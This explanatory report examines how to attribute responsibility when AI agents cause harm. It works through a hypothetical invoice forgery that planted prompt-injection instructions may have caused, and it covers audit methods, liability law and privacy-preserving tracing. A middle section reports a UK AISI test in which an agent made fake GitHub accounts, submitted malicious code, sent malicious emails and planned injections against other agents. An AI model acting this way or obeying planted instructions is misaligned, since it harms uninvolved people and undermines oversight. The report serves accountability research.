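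| An outsider planted instructions | A message containing the instructions or the false bank details, which reminder-7 read before it wrote the invoice | No mention of the invoice or the account in anything the agents read |
| The model did it unprompted | No source for the invoice in any request or document, and similar forgeries when the agent runs again | A source for the invoice elsewhere in the log |

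The payment may be better evidence than the log. The customer's money arrived, so the account on the invoice exists. Made-up bank details rarely match a working account, so the model probably didn't invent these. The receiving bank can find out who opened the account and where the money went next. If the money went to Dana, that is evidence against her. If the account belongs to an honest supplier whose details were in another file, the model probably mixed up two records.

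More than one explanation can be true at once. A stranger's message could lead the agent to send a forged invoice only because the employer let an agent that reads outside messages send invoices without approval. The employer may have been careless under any of the other three explanations, so finding another culprit doesn't clear the employer.

The last explanation is the hardest to establish. An investigator reaches it by finding no other source for the invoice, but if a document is missing from the log, the investigator can't tell whether it ever existed. Asking the agent doesn't help much, because a language model can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, gave contradictory accounts of who had set it up.

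### What an audit verdict contains

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor must establish to reach a verdict they can defend. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Suppose the employer's rules required a finance manager to approve every invoice, and a filter had blocked reminder-7's first attempt. The verdict on the forged invoice would be as follows.

| Part | Auditor's question | Entry |
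|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | What happened? | Reminder-7 emailed the invoice |
| Context (c) | In what circumstances? | Second attempt, after a filter blocked the first |
| Compliance (ν) | Did it break a stated rule? | Yes, nobody approved the invoice |
| Responsible chain (r) | Through whom did it come about? | Reminder-7, the main agent, Dana |
| Integrity (σ) | What protects the evidence? | Signed and hash-chained records |

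The fourth entry traces the email but doesn't settle who is to blame. The compliance entry can also mislead, because it depends on the rules the company chose to write. If Dana's employer had never required approval for invoices, the same email would have complied with every rule. A careless deployer could therefore get a better verdict than a careful one, so an auditor has to judge the rules as well as the agent's conduct.

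Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log supports the fourth entry. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the person who started the task. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover per action, counting back from the agent that acted. Suppose two logs each cover four actions by reminder-7, whose true chains each have three links.

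| Log | Links recovered for each action | Attribution completeness | Attribution chain depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 50% | 2.25 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0% | 2 |

The two logs have similar average depths, but log A leads to Dana half the time and log B never does. The person is always the last link, so a company that reports only average depth could appear to trace actions well while never identifying anyone.

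Completeness has the opposite fault because it counts links only up to the first missing one. A log that names reminder-7 and Dana but omits the main agent scores one link out of three, even though an investigator would still have Dana's name. Neither measure fits a task that merges requests from several people. For such a task, Nian and colleagues would recover a network of influences instead of a single chain.

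Nobody has yet shown the whole method working. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited a single deployed system, and they do not say what score would be good enough.

### Software that looks for the faulty step

An agent's run can have hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to use language models to find the step that went wrong. Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, people marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the run to fail, and the agent that made it. The best methods in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

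Later systems do better. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained for this job, which beat much larger general models from 2025 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the most accurate recent results on finding the exact step. Its software starts from the final result and works backwards. It keeps every step of the agent that produced the result, then adds earlier steps connected to them by a hand-off or by a repeated number, name or phrase. A language model reads those steps in detail, along with a short outline of the rest, and picks the decisive error. In the invoice case, the false account number might lead back to a stranger's message.

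With the language model GLM-5.3-Flash, the software performed as follows.

| Test | Failed runs | Average steps | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled automatically | 126 | 8.7 | 68.3% | 54.8% |
| Who&When, teams designed by hand | 58 | 51.6 | 62.1% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA, a 2026 collection of longer runs | 1,140 | 156 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the software named the right agent more often, in 69.6% of cases across all of Who&When, but it still named the right step in about 46%. Accuracy falls sharply on longer runs. On LongRCA, the software came within five steps of the right place in only 36% of runs. Length may not be the only reason, because Luo and colleagues gave the software the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA.

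Selecting the evidence matters a lot. When the same model received whole LongRCA logs and had to answer in one go, it found the exact step about 1% of the time and used more than twice as much text. An investigator with a long log should therefore follow the links between records before asking a model for an opinion.

At these error rates, the software can suggest where to look but shouldn't decide who is to blame. The tests also compare each answer with a single marked step, whereas *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps could often plausibly be blamed for a failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) reduces the doubt about the right answer by creating the failures deliberately. Its developers replayed the start of each successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause, though real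 failures may be messier.

In all these tests, the "responsible agent" is also a piece of software, so a correct answer of "reminder-7" would not show which of the four explanations of the forged invoice is true.

### Running the agent again

Finding a suspicious message in the log doesn't prove that it caused the forgery, since Reminder-7 may have read and ignored it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators can't tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the agent to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and let the agent run again.

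Counting successful attacks can mislead about which routes are most dangerous. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through replies from outside services. But 84.6% of the test cases that could be classified used that route, so the figure mostly reflects the makeup of the collection.

For the forged invoice, an investigator could restore reminder-7 to the moment before it read the stranger's message and run it 100 times with the message and 100 times without. Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the same kind of difference:

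```
contribution = P(harm, given what happened)
             - P(harm, without that party's decision)
```

Suppose reminder-7 forges an invoice in 62 of the 100 runs with the message and in 2 of the 100 without it. The message's contribution is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60, which is strong evidence of planted instructions. If the agent had forged invoices about equally often either way, the investigator would look at the model or the employer's settings instead.

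The investigator can test those settings too. Suppose keeping the message but requiring approval for invoices cuts the forgeries from 62 in 100 to five. The employer's decision not to require approval then contributed 0.57. Dana's request contributed 0.62, because reminder-7 would not have run without it. The three figures add up to far more than 1 because the forgery depended on all three causes.

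Causal contribution alone therefore can't determine who is responsible. Hu and colleagues multiply each party's contribution by 1 if that party should have foreseen the harm and by 0 if not. This leaves Dana with no responsibility, but her employer probably still has some because prompt injection is a well-known risk. Any responsibility that individual parties don't bear goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by setting standards or providing compensation. The shares must add up to 1, but the formula doesn't determine the institutions' share, so someone still has to decide it.

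The formula also has no term for intent, which is a bigger problem. It covers only the parties that build, deploy or maintain a system, so it leaves out the criminal who planted the message. If an investigator added that person, the criminal's contribution would be 0.60 and the careless employer's 0.57, making them almost equally responsible. Few people would accept that division of blame, though the calculation is useful for testing what caused the harm.

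Reruns are also easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the program's place in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that place removed every difference. An expert who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the fault.

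That experiment did not use a language model. When a model runs on a provider's computers, it may be impossible to repeat a run exactly, so an investigator would have to compare how often the forgery occurs over many runs. The provider may also have withdrawn the version that reminder-7 used. Dana's employer can improve its chances by saving the agent's state and the outside replies it received, but only the provider can keep the old model available.

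### When only the text survives

An investigator sometimes has no log. The customer who received the forged invoice has only the email, and people often copy agents' writing into reports without recording where it came from. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the text itself, a method called implicit execution tracing.

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Implicit execution tracing gives each agent a secret key, which slightly changes the odds of each choice in a pattern specific to that agent. Readers shouldn't notice the pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys can score each stretch of text against every key and find where the best match changes from one agent to another.

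In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method correctly assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the agent that wrote them. For general language models guessing from the text alone, the figure was less than 33%. Two existing ways of marking text, adapted for the same purpose, reached roughly 74% to 84%, so the new method is modestly better than those.

Finding the agent at fault is harder than finding the author. The same team removed the agents' names from the Who&When runs and asked models which agent had caused each failure. The models were right in 33% to 54% of cases with the names intact, but at most 4.2% without them. Adding the marks to the nameless runs raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The marks therefore recover about half of the accuracy lost by removing the names, but the models still choose the wrong agent more than three times in four.

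The method works only if every agent cooperates. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the experiments did not test attempts to remove or forge them. A company also has to control how the model chooses its words, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. For Dana's customer, the email service's records would be far more useful. The marks are better suited to a company that runs its own models and wants to know which of its agents wrote a paragraph.

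### A test where nobody asked for the attack

Responsibility can be disputed even when the operator is known and has good logs, as an incident at UK AISI shows. The institute was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI reports that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They soon found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub during one run.

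The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the institute's account, which Willison quotes, the agent created one GitHub account to submit the code and another to pose as a second person who supported the change. It also sent targeted emails with malicious content and planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. The project's maintainer refused the code. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in all by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm.

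The first explanation fails because nobody had asked for an attack on a real project. The second and fourth are harder to tell apart. UK AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, as it may do when testing models, and the agents could reach the internet. The lack of any network restrictions surprised Willison most. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports the institute's warning that its test design and settings had encouraged the behaviour. But the institute said that no specific prompt had led to the deception.

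A deployer can also tell an agent what it must not do. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute said it had not previously been clear "that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. This is a reasonable defence for the fake accounts, since the institute had never seen a model deceive people so seriously outside a simulation. It is a weaker defence for the open internet connection, because an institute that tests models for hacking skills knows better than almost any other deployer what such a connection makes possible.

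The model might have believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. UK AISI tested this by replaying the scenario and published the results in October. The model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely and gives more reason to examine how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

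The institute quickly traced the attack to one run of one model. Months of further work narrowed down the cause but did not establish how responsibility should be divided between the institute and Anthropic. Because the maintainer refused the code, there may never be a lawsuit to decide that question.

### How the law divides responsibility

Crimes such as fraud generally require intent, so a record showing that Dana asked only for reminders would usually protect her from a fraud charge. The customer could still claim compensation from her employer.

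The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

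Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so nobody needed a detailed log. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. It also left open whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the software. Still, its reasoning would make it hard for Dana's employer to tell the customer that reminder-7 alone was to blame.

California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that the system caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that AB 316 and SB 53, the state's safety law for frontier developers, don't determine how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the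 system's design.

That division depends on which explanation of the invoice is true. If Dana asked for a forgery, she is liable, and her employer may be too, because employers are often liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the employer set the agent up carelessly, the customer has an ordinary negligence claim. *Agentic AI Part II*, an overview by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that courts will ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing its AI supplier. The supplier could also be sued if it failed to warn customers about known risks.

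If an outsider planted the instructions, the outsider is the obvious defendant but may be impossible to find. The customer would then try to show that a careful employer would have prevented the attack. If the model acted unprompted, the employer may have done everything a careful company would do. That leaves the developer, but the customer would have to show what the developer did wrong, using evidence that mostly belongs to the developer.

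Responsibility is harder to decide when agents from several companies are involved. Srinivasan (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that AB 316 needs extending to cases where such agents combine without a person directly authorising it. One option is to let the victim recover the full loss from any of the developers, who would then settle the shares among themselves. Another is to divide the loss according to fault. Courts could also presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise. The presumption would spare a victim from reconstructing every hand-off, but it could be unfair to the developer of a sound main agent that passed work to a faulty one. Srinivasan also wants logs at every hand-off and identity standards that connect agents to their developers.

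### Whether the law needs to change

Two recent articles in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argue that current law leaves gaps. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps especially serious for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In an earlier commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argued that harm from AI is likely to be fairly traceable to particular systems and to the people who developed and deployed them. He therefore considers liability a good way to influence those people's behaviour, but thinks existing law does too little to deter very large harms.

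This argument depends on tracing, because a developer that expects nobody to connect a harm to its model has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that, with federal AI legislation moving slowly in the US, lawsuits are one of the main ways for victims to get redress in the near term.

Other lawyers doubt that agents need special rules. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the "technological exceptionalism" of claims that existing liability law is inadequate. An essay in Lawfare argues that users should bear more responsibility the better they can understand an agent's risks, provided that developers tell them about its limitations. Making developers pay for every mistake might keep useful but imperfect tools off the market. The essay accepts that this reasoning fails for systems too complex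 for users to assess, such as self-driving cars.

The sceptics have a good case on the forged invoice, because the customer has an identifiable company to sue and courts already know how to decide whether a business took reasonable care. Existing law works much less well when the deployer is anonymous or has no money, as may be true of MJ Rathbun's operator, or when only the developer could have prevented the harm.

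The EU has partly addressed the problem of evidence. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A business that paid a forged invoice would still have to rely on national law.

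## Privacy and the limits of recording everything

To work out who was to blame for the forged invoice, an investigator would want Dana's exact words, every message the agents read and the settings her employer chose. A law requiring every deployer to keep such records would help victims, but it would also create detailed records of the lives of people whose agents never harm anyone.

### What an agent's log reveals

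The CAT records that a customer ordered 1,000 shares at a certain price, but not the reason. An agent's log often includes the reason, because people explain what they want when they set a task. Flanagan's example is a traveller who wants a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a secret job interview. Telling an agent all this reveals far more than visiting airline websites would. The instruction also shows which decisions the person was willing to leave to software.

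Suppose Nadia gives her agent this instruction. With invented details, the log might include the following.

| Tool call | What the record reveals |
|---|---|
| Look up an airline's rules on carrying insulin | Nadia probably has diabetes |
| Read her work calendar | When her employer expects her, and whom she meets |
| Search for fares under £120 | Roughly what she can afford |
| Email a company to confirm a time | She is applying for a job there |
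| Request a day's leave | The reason she gave her employer, which may be untrue |

The log holds all of this information, while each outside service has only one piece. If Nadia's employer supplied the agent, the employer is the deployer and keeps the log, so it can read about the interview.

The agent could have inferred Nadia's diabetes without her mentioning it. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, warns that agents may infer health and other sensitive details while doing an unrelated task. Such details need an extra legal justification under UK law, so a company can't assume that a travel agent's log contains only travel data. The log also covers people who never chose to use the agent, such as the recruiter and the colleagues in Nadia's calendar.

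Some proposals would record even more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, as well as its inputs, tool calls and outputs. That could help explain why reminder-7 forged an invoice. But if Nadia's agent had considered telling her employer that she was ill and then dropped the idea, the log would still contain the lie, even though Nadia never told it or thought of it.

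Linking records between services adds to the risk, as Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge about their own design. An airline that received the full audit context with Nadia's booking could estimate the size of the task, see which other agents took part and work out how the steps fitted together. If one of those agents belonged to a diabetes clinic, the airline would learn about her health without seeing any prompts. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that companies already use similar data from their own systems to profile accounts, and that attackers use it to study their targets.

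### What each protective measure hides and costs

Their draft suggests several ways to reduce these risks, and each makes tracing harder for somebody.

A log can store a hash of an email instead of the text, which stays with the deployer. This hides the content from the log's operator and its other readers, but an investigator can then read the email only if someone still has a copy. Short or predictable text, such as "approved" or a social security number, is also easy to recover from a plain hash. Adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. Neither hashing nor salting hides that something happened at a certain time, because the receipt from a transparency log shows that.

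Using a different identifier for each service stops the services from matching their records. Nadia might be 7Q to the airline and M2 to the email service, and only the issuer of the codes would know that both are hers. This also makes investigators' work much harder. FINRA got its best results with the CAT from a code that is the same at every broker. With separate codes, a fraudster who used ten email services would look like ten customers until the issuer connected them.

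A service can store an identifier or a tool's reply without being able to read it if the data is encrypted so that only a named auditor can decrypt it. This protects Nadia from the airline, but a victim has to persuade the auditor to act, and nobody can read the records if the auditor loses the key. The service also can't use the encrypted identifier to investigate its own faults.

When a request leaves a company's systems, software can replace the whole delegation chain with an opaque code, such as a random number. The email service would then store that code instead of Dana, the main agent and reminder-7, and only Dana's employer could look up what it stands for. Outsiders can't see the names or how the company organises its agents. But investigators then depend on the employer, which may be the suspect and may say that it has lost the lookup table.

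Of these measures, only short retention also protects people from the company that holds the records and from a future government, because neither can use records that have been deleted. But it also destroys evidence. The customer complained a month after paying the forged invoice, so under a two-week limit the relevant records would have been deleted before the investigation began.

Names can also be stored separately from the records, as they have been in the US since the SEC removed them from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of stock and options trades. Anyone who reads the log sees only codes, and an investigator must make a second request to get a name. He et al. see an advantage in having separate agencies hold the names and the records, as China's registry does, because every request for a name leaves paperwork at both. If the names were protected by encryption instead,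 someone might be able to decrypt them without leaving such a trace.

### Why removing names is not enough

People are often recognisable from the data that remains after their names are removed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using invented customers and deliberately broken workflows. In one run, the output contained 16 records belonging to customer B instead of the expected 64 belonging to customer A.

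The test compared six ways of preparing a log for sharing. Before each log was shared, software removed or replaced some of its contents. A repair program then tried to fix the fault using only the shared version, while matching software tried to pick the right customer from a list of 32.

| What the shared log contained | Correct output in faulty runs (of 210) | Right customer singled out (of 240 runs) |
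|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 65 |
| Placeholders for email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns | 140 | 225 |
| No fields naming the records' owners | 140 | 221 |
| Only counts, settings and other metadata | 115 | 0 |
| Metadata plus the results of comparisons | 210 | 0 |
| New codes for customers in every run | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the faults did no damage, so even a program that repaired nothing would have scored 20 in the middle column. The full log exposed the right customer in every run, but it often exposed other customers too, so the matching software couldn't identify the right one. Replacing email addresses with placeholders made privacy worse because it removed many of the other customers but missed addresses stored in encoded form, leaving only the right customer exposed.

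The comparisons worked much better. The software that prepared the log checked whether the records belonged to the customer named in the request and shared only the answer. In Dana's case, a log could record that the email's recipient was not on the overdue list. An investigator would know that something had gone wrong without learning who the recipient was. But somebody must choose the comparisons in advance. When Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written repair program, it succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty runs with the comparisons and in all 42 with the codes.

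The two successful methods still leaked information through record counts. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of 240 runs, whichever of 15 methods had prepared the log. Removing certain counts from the version with comparisons stopped this attack, and the original repair program still worked. Real logs would probably be harder to protect, because they contain free text and the attacker may know much more than a count. For example, Nadia's manager could recognise her from just the date of her day off.

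### Signatures that only an authority can trace

Group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, let a service confirm that a registered person stands behind an action without learning who it is. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out the parts of a modern scheme. For an AI agent, they could work like this:

1. An issuer checks Nadia's identity and registers her, and her device gets a secret signing key.
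2. Her agent uses the key to sign an email that it sends for her.
3. The email service checks the signature with a public key that is the same for everyone in the group. It learns that some registered person's key made the signature, but not whose.
4. If the email turns out to be fraudulent, a separate authority, the opener, uses its own secret key to find out who signed.
5. The opener produces a proof that the signature came from Nadia's key, which anyone can check.

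The proof prevents a dishonest opener from blaming an innocent person, because nobody can make a signature that opens to two different people. The proof doesn't show that Nadia controlled the key at the time.

Group signatures have an opener, unlike the personhood credentials described earlier, which nobody can trace to a name, and unlike ring signatures, in which a signer picks other people's public keys and signs as one of that group. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) notes that a ring signature suits a whistleblower because nobody can ever open it, which would also make it useless to a fraud victim. In some group signature schemes, services can tell when two signatures come from the same person. That would help an email service block a spammer, but opening one signature then identifies the person behind all of them.

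A party that alone held the tracing key could trace anyone it liked. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) criticises such designs and proposes requiring several notaries to approve each tracing. The number of approvals required could depend on how serious the case is.

### A quorum of three out of five

Suppose a court office, a privacy regulator, a consumer group, a university and a bar association share the opening key, and any three of them can use it. In this example the key is 42, although a real one would have dozens of digits. Whoever sets up the system picks two random numbers, here 7 and 13, and builds a formula in which the key is the value at x = 0:

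```
f(x) = 42 + 7x + 13x²   (remainder after dividing by 101)
```

Each opener gets the value for its own number and keeps it secret.

| Opener | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Court office | 1 | 62 |
| Privacy regulator | 2 | 7 |
| Consumer group | 3 | 79 |
| University | 4 | 76 |
| Bar association | 5 | 99 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three openers can recover the key. For the first three, the calculation is:

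```
3 × 62 − 3 × 7 + 79 = 244
244 − 2 × 101 = 42
```

Two openers who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. For every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one curve fits both shares, so no key is more likely than another. *A Cryptographic Study of Some Digital Signature Schemes* gives the general rule that if it takes t people to recover a secret, t − 1 of them working together learn nothing about it.

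The openers should never put the key together, because anyone who saw it could open every signature in the system. Each opener would use its share to calculate part of the result needed to open a single signature. If the forged invoice carried a group signature, the customer would take it to court, and three openers would check that the court order named that signature. Their combined results would identify one registered person without opening the other signatures in the email service's log.

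### When the openers are hacked or pressured

If each opener has a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, then with a single opener there would be a 5% chance each year that everyone is exposed. With five openers, a thief who needs three shares would have about a 0.12% chance of getting them. Requiring all five shares would protect even better against theft, but tracing would fail if any opener lost its share. If each opener also had a 5% chance of losing its share in a given year, tracing would fail in about 23% of years, compared with about 0.12% if three of the five shares were enough.

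These figures assume that the openers fail independently, which is the weakest part of the argument. A single attack could compromise five openers running the same software, and one government could compel all five, a risk that He and colleagues note for any quorum whose members are in one country. Choosing openers in several countries would make abuse harder, but legitimate requests would take longer and some openers might refuse them.

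Attackers have already broken into systems built for lawful access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US authorities found that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A system for tracing agents to people would be at least as attractive to attackers, because it could reveal who was behind millions of private tasks.

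Abuse can also be legal. A parliament that sets up the openers to trace fraud could later let them trace copyright infringement or the organisers of a protest. A quorum does little to prevent that unless three of the openers are willing to disobey the law.

### Erasure and append-only logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in similar form after Brexit, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The same reasoning counts against keeping every prompt in case of a dispute.

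The GDPR allows logs with a definite purpose, such as security. People can ask a company to erase their data, but the company may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Dana's employer could therefore keep the records of the forged invoice while the customer was suing, but it would have trouble justifying keeping ten years of Dana's unrelated requests.

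An append-only log makes erasure difficult because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. A company should therefore log only salted hashes of names and prompts, and keep the text and salts elsewhere. It can then erase the data by deleting the text and its salt. The hash stays in the log, but without the salt nobody can use it to check a guess at the original text.

Until then, the hash may count as personal data for some organisations and not for others. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not automatically personal for every organisation that receives them. Their status depends on whether the organisation can reasonably identify the person. The operator of a transparency log might therefore hold no personal data, while Dana's employer, which has the text, holds personal data about the same event.

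### The European court rulings on blanket retention

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*, partly because it covered everyone, including people with no connection to crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled out national laws that required the same kind of general retention to fight crime.

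Later rulings made exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It also allowed companies to keep network addresses to help solve serious crimes. In 2024, it let France use stored network addresses to find people who share pirated films and music, as long as companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can draw detailed conclusions about a person's private life.

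These cases were about communications records without their contents. A log of prompts and tool calls reveals far more, so an EU law that made every deployer keep complete logs for the police would probably fail in court. A law that required deployers to keep only a code linking an action to a person, stored separately from all other data, would have a better chance under the 2024 ruling. The AI Act's logging duty is easier to defend than either, because it covers a list of high-risk uses and is meant to check that the systems work safely.

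### US law on records that companies hold

Investors have invoked the Fourth Amendment against the CAT. Under that amendment, the Supreme Court has long given less protection to information that people hand to a company, such as bank records (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) and dialled phone numbers (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979). But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. The court stressed how much those records reveal and how hard it is to avoid creating them.

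An agent's log could come under either line of cases. A record of one payment resembles the bank records in *Miller*. A log of six months of Nadia's instructions is closer to the location records in *Carpenter*, because it reveals more about her than her phone's location does, and because she will have little choice about creating it if employers and public services come to expect people to use agents. A 1986 federal statute also limits access to stored communications, but Congress wrote it with email in mind, and its application to agents' logs is uncertain.

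Private parties can still obtain logs through a lawsuit. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times's US copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. A company that promises to delete logs after 30 days may therefore have to keep them longer if it is sued.

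### What the UK regulator asked in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how companies apply data protection law to agents. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

The ICO wants more logging as well as less data. Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) lists what the ICO asked companies to show, including structured, tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. The ICO admitted that policy alone can't solve many of the problems. A code based on these requests might require companies to keep a log and justify each field in it.

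*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI about recent tests and deployments in which some agents reportedly got around protections. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### Whether compulsory records are mass surveillance

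Opponents of compulsory records can argue that mass surveillance begins when a government has data collected on everyone, whether or not anybody reads it. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2014, when it held that the duty to retain communications data was itself an interference with private life. No law makes a human assistant write down every instruction and keep the notes in case the police want them. An agent's records would also include a person's reasons and worries, and possibly reasoning that came only from the software. People who knew this might not ask an agent about an abortion, a debt or a violent partner. Rules on access would not reassure them, because a later government could change the rules after the data had been collected. Replacing names with codes would not reassure them either if a few known facts were enough to identify someone.

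The best reply to the privacy objection is that victims need someone to sue. Of the four ways of holding agents to account that He and colleagues compare (making their actions visible, giving them reputations, preventing harmful actions and tracing actions to a person), only tracing meets this need. With the others, one can watch an anonymous actor "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". Tracing after a complaint can also be less intrusive than scanning everyone's prompts beforehand, which companies and governments will have more reason to do if nobody can find a culprit afterwards. A car's number plate lets the police find its keeper after a hit-and-run, but it doesn't record where the car has been.

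He and colleagues slightly overstate their case. A fund could compensate victims without anyone identifying the person responsible, as Britain's does for people injured by untraced drivers, though it wouldn't stop that person from doing it again.

The number plate comparison strengthens supporters' case for a short record that ties a harmful act to a person. It doesn't justify a compulsory store of prompts and reasoning, which is more like a recording of every conversation in the car, so opponents have the better argument about full logs.

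### Rules that could meet both concerns

He et al. use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a record tied to an identity. There may be no such records, or there may be one for each session, call or message. More detailed records make more actions traceable, but they also let a service link more of an agent's actions to each other. A workable law would set the level of detail according to the harm an action can do to others.

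| Choice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Actions covered | Payments, messages to outsiders, public posts and changes to other people's systems |
| Actions left out | Look-ups, drafts, and reading one's own files and calendar |
| Compulsory record | The time, the type of action, a salted hash of the content and a group signature that services can't link to the signer's other actions |
| Who keeps it | The service that received the call, with no central database |
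| Prompts and other contents | Businesses keep them for 90 days for the covered actions. Private individuals have no duty to keep them |
| Retention of the compulsory record | Six months, or longer for a specific action once someone has complained about it |
| Access to a name | A court order for one action, carried out by three of five openers, who later notify the person and publish how many names they have revealed |

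These rules would have been enough in the invoice case. The email service would still have had the signature when the customer complained a month later. Three openers could have identified the employer as the registered party, and the employer would have had the prompts and messages that show what went wrong. Nadia's search for rules on insulin would have left no compulsory record. Her email to the recruiter would have left one, but the email service could not have used the signature to link it to anything else she did.

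A fraud that took seven months to discover would be untraceable, and so would a stalker who used an agent only to look up someone's address. If a private individual's agent did harm, investigators could find the person but might never learn what they had asked the agent to do. Police are in roughly the same position after most crimes that people commit without an agent.

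## How attackers avoid being traced, and what can still catch them

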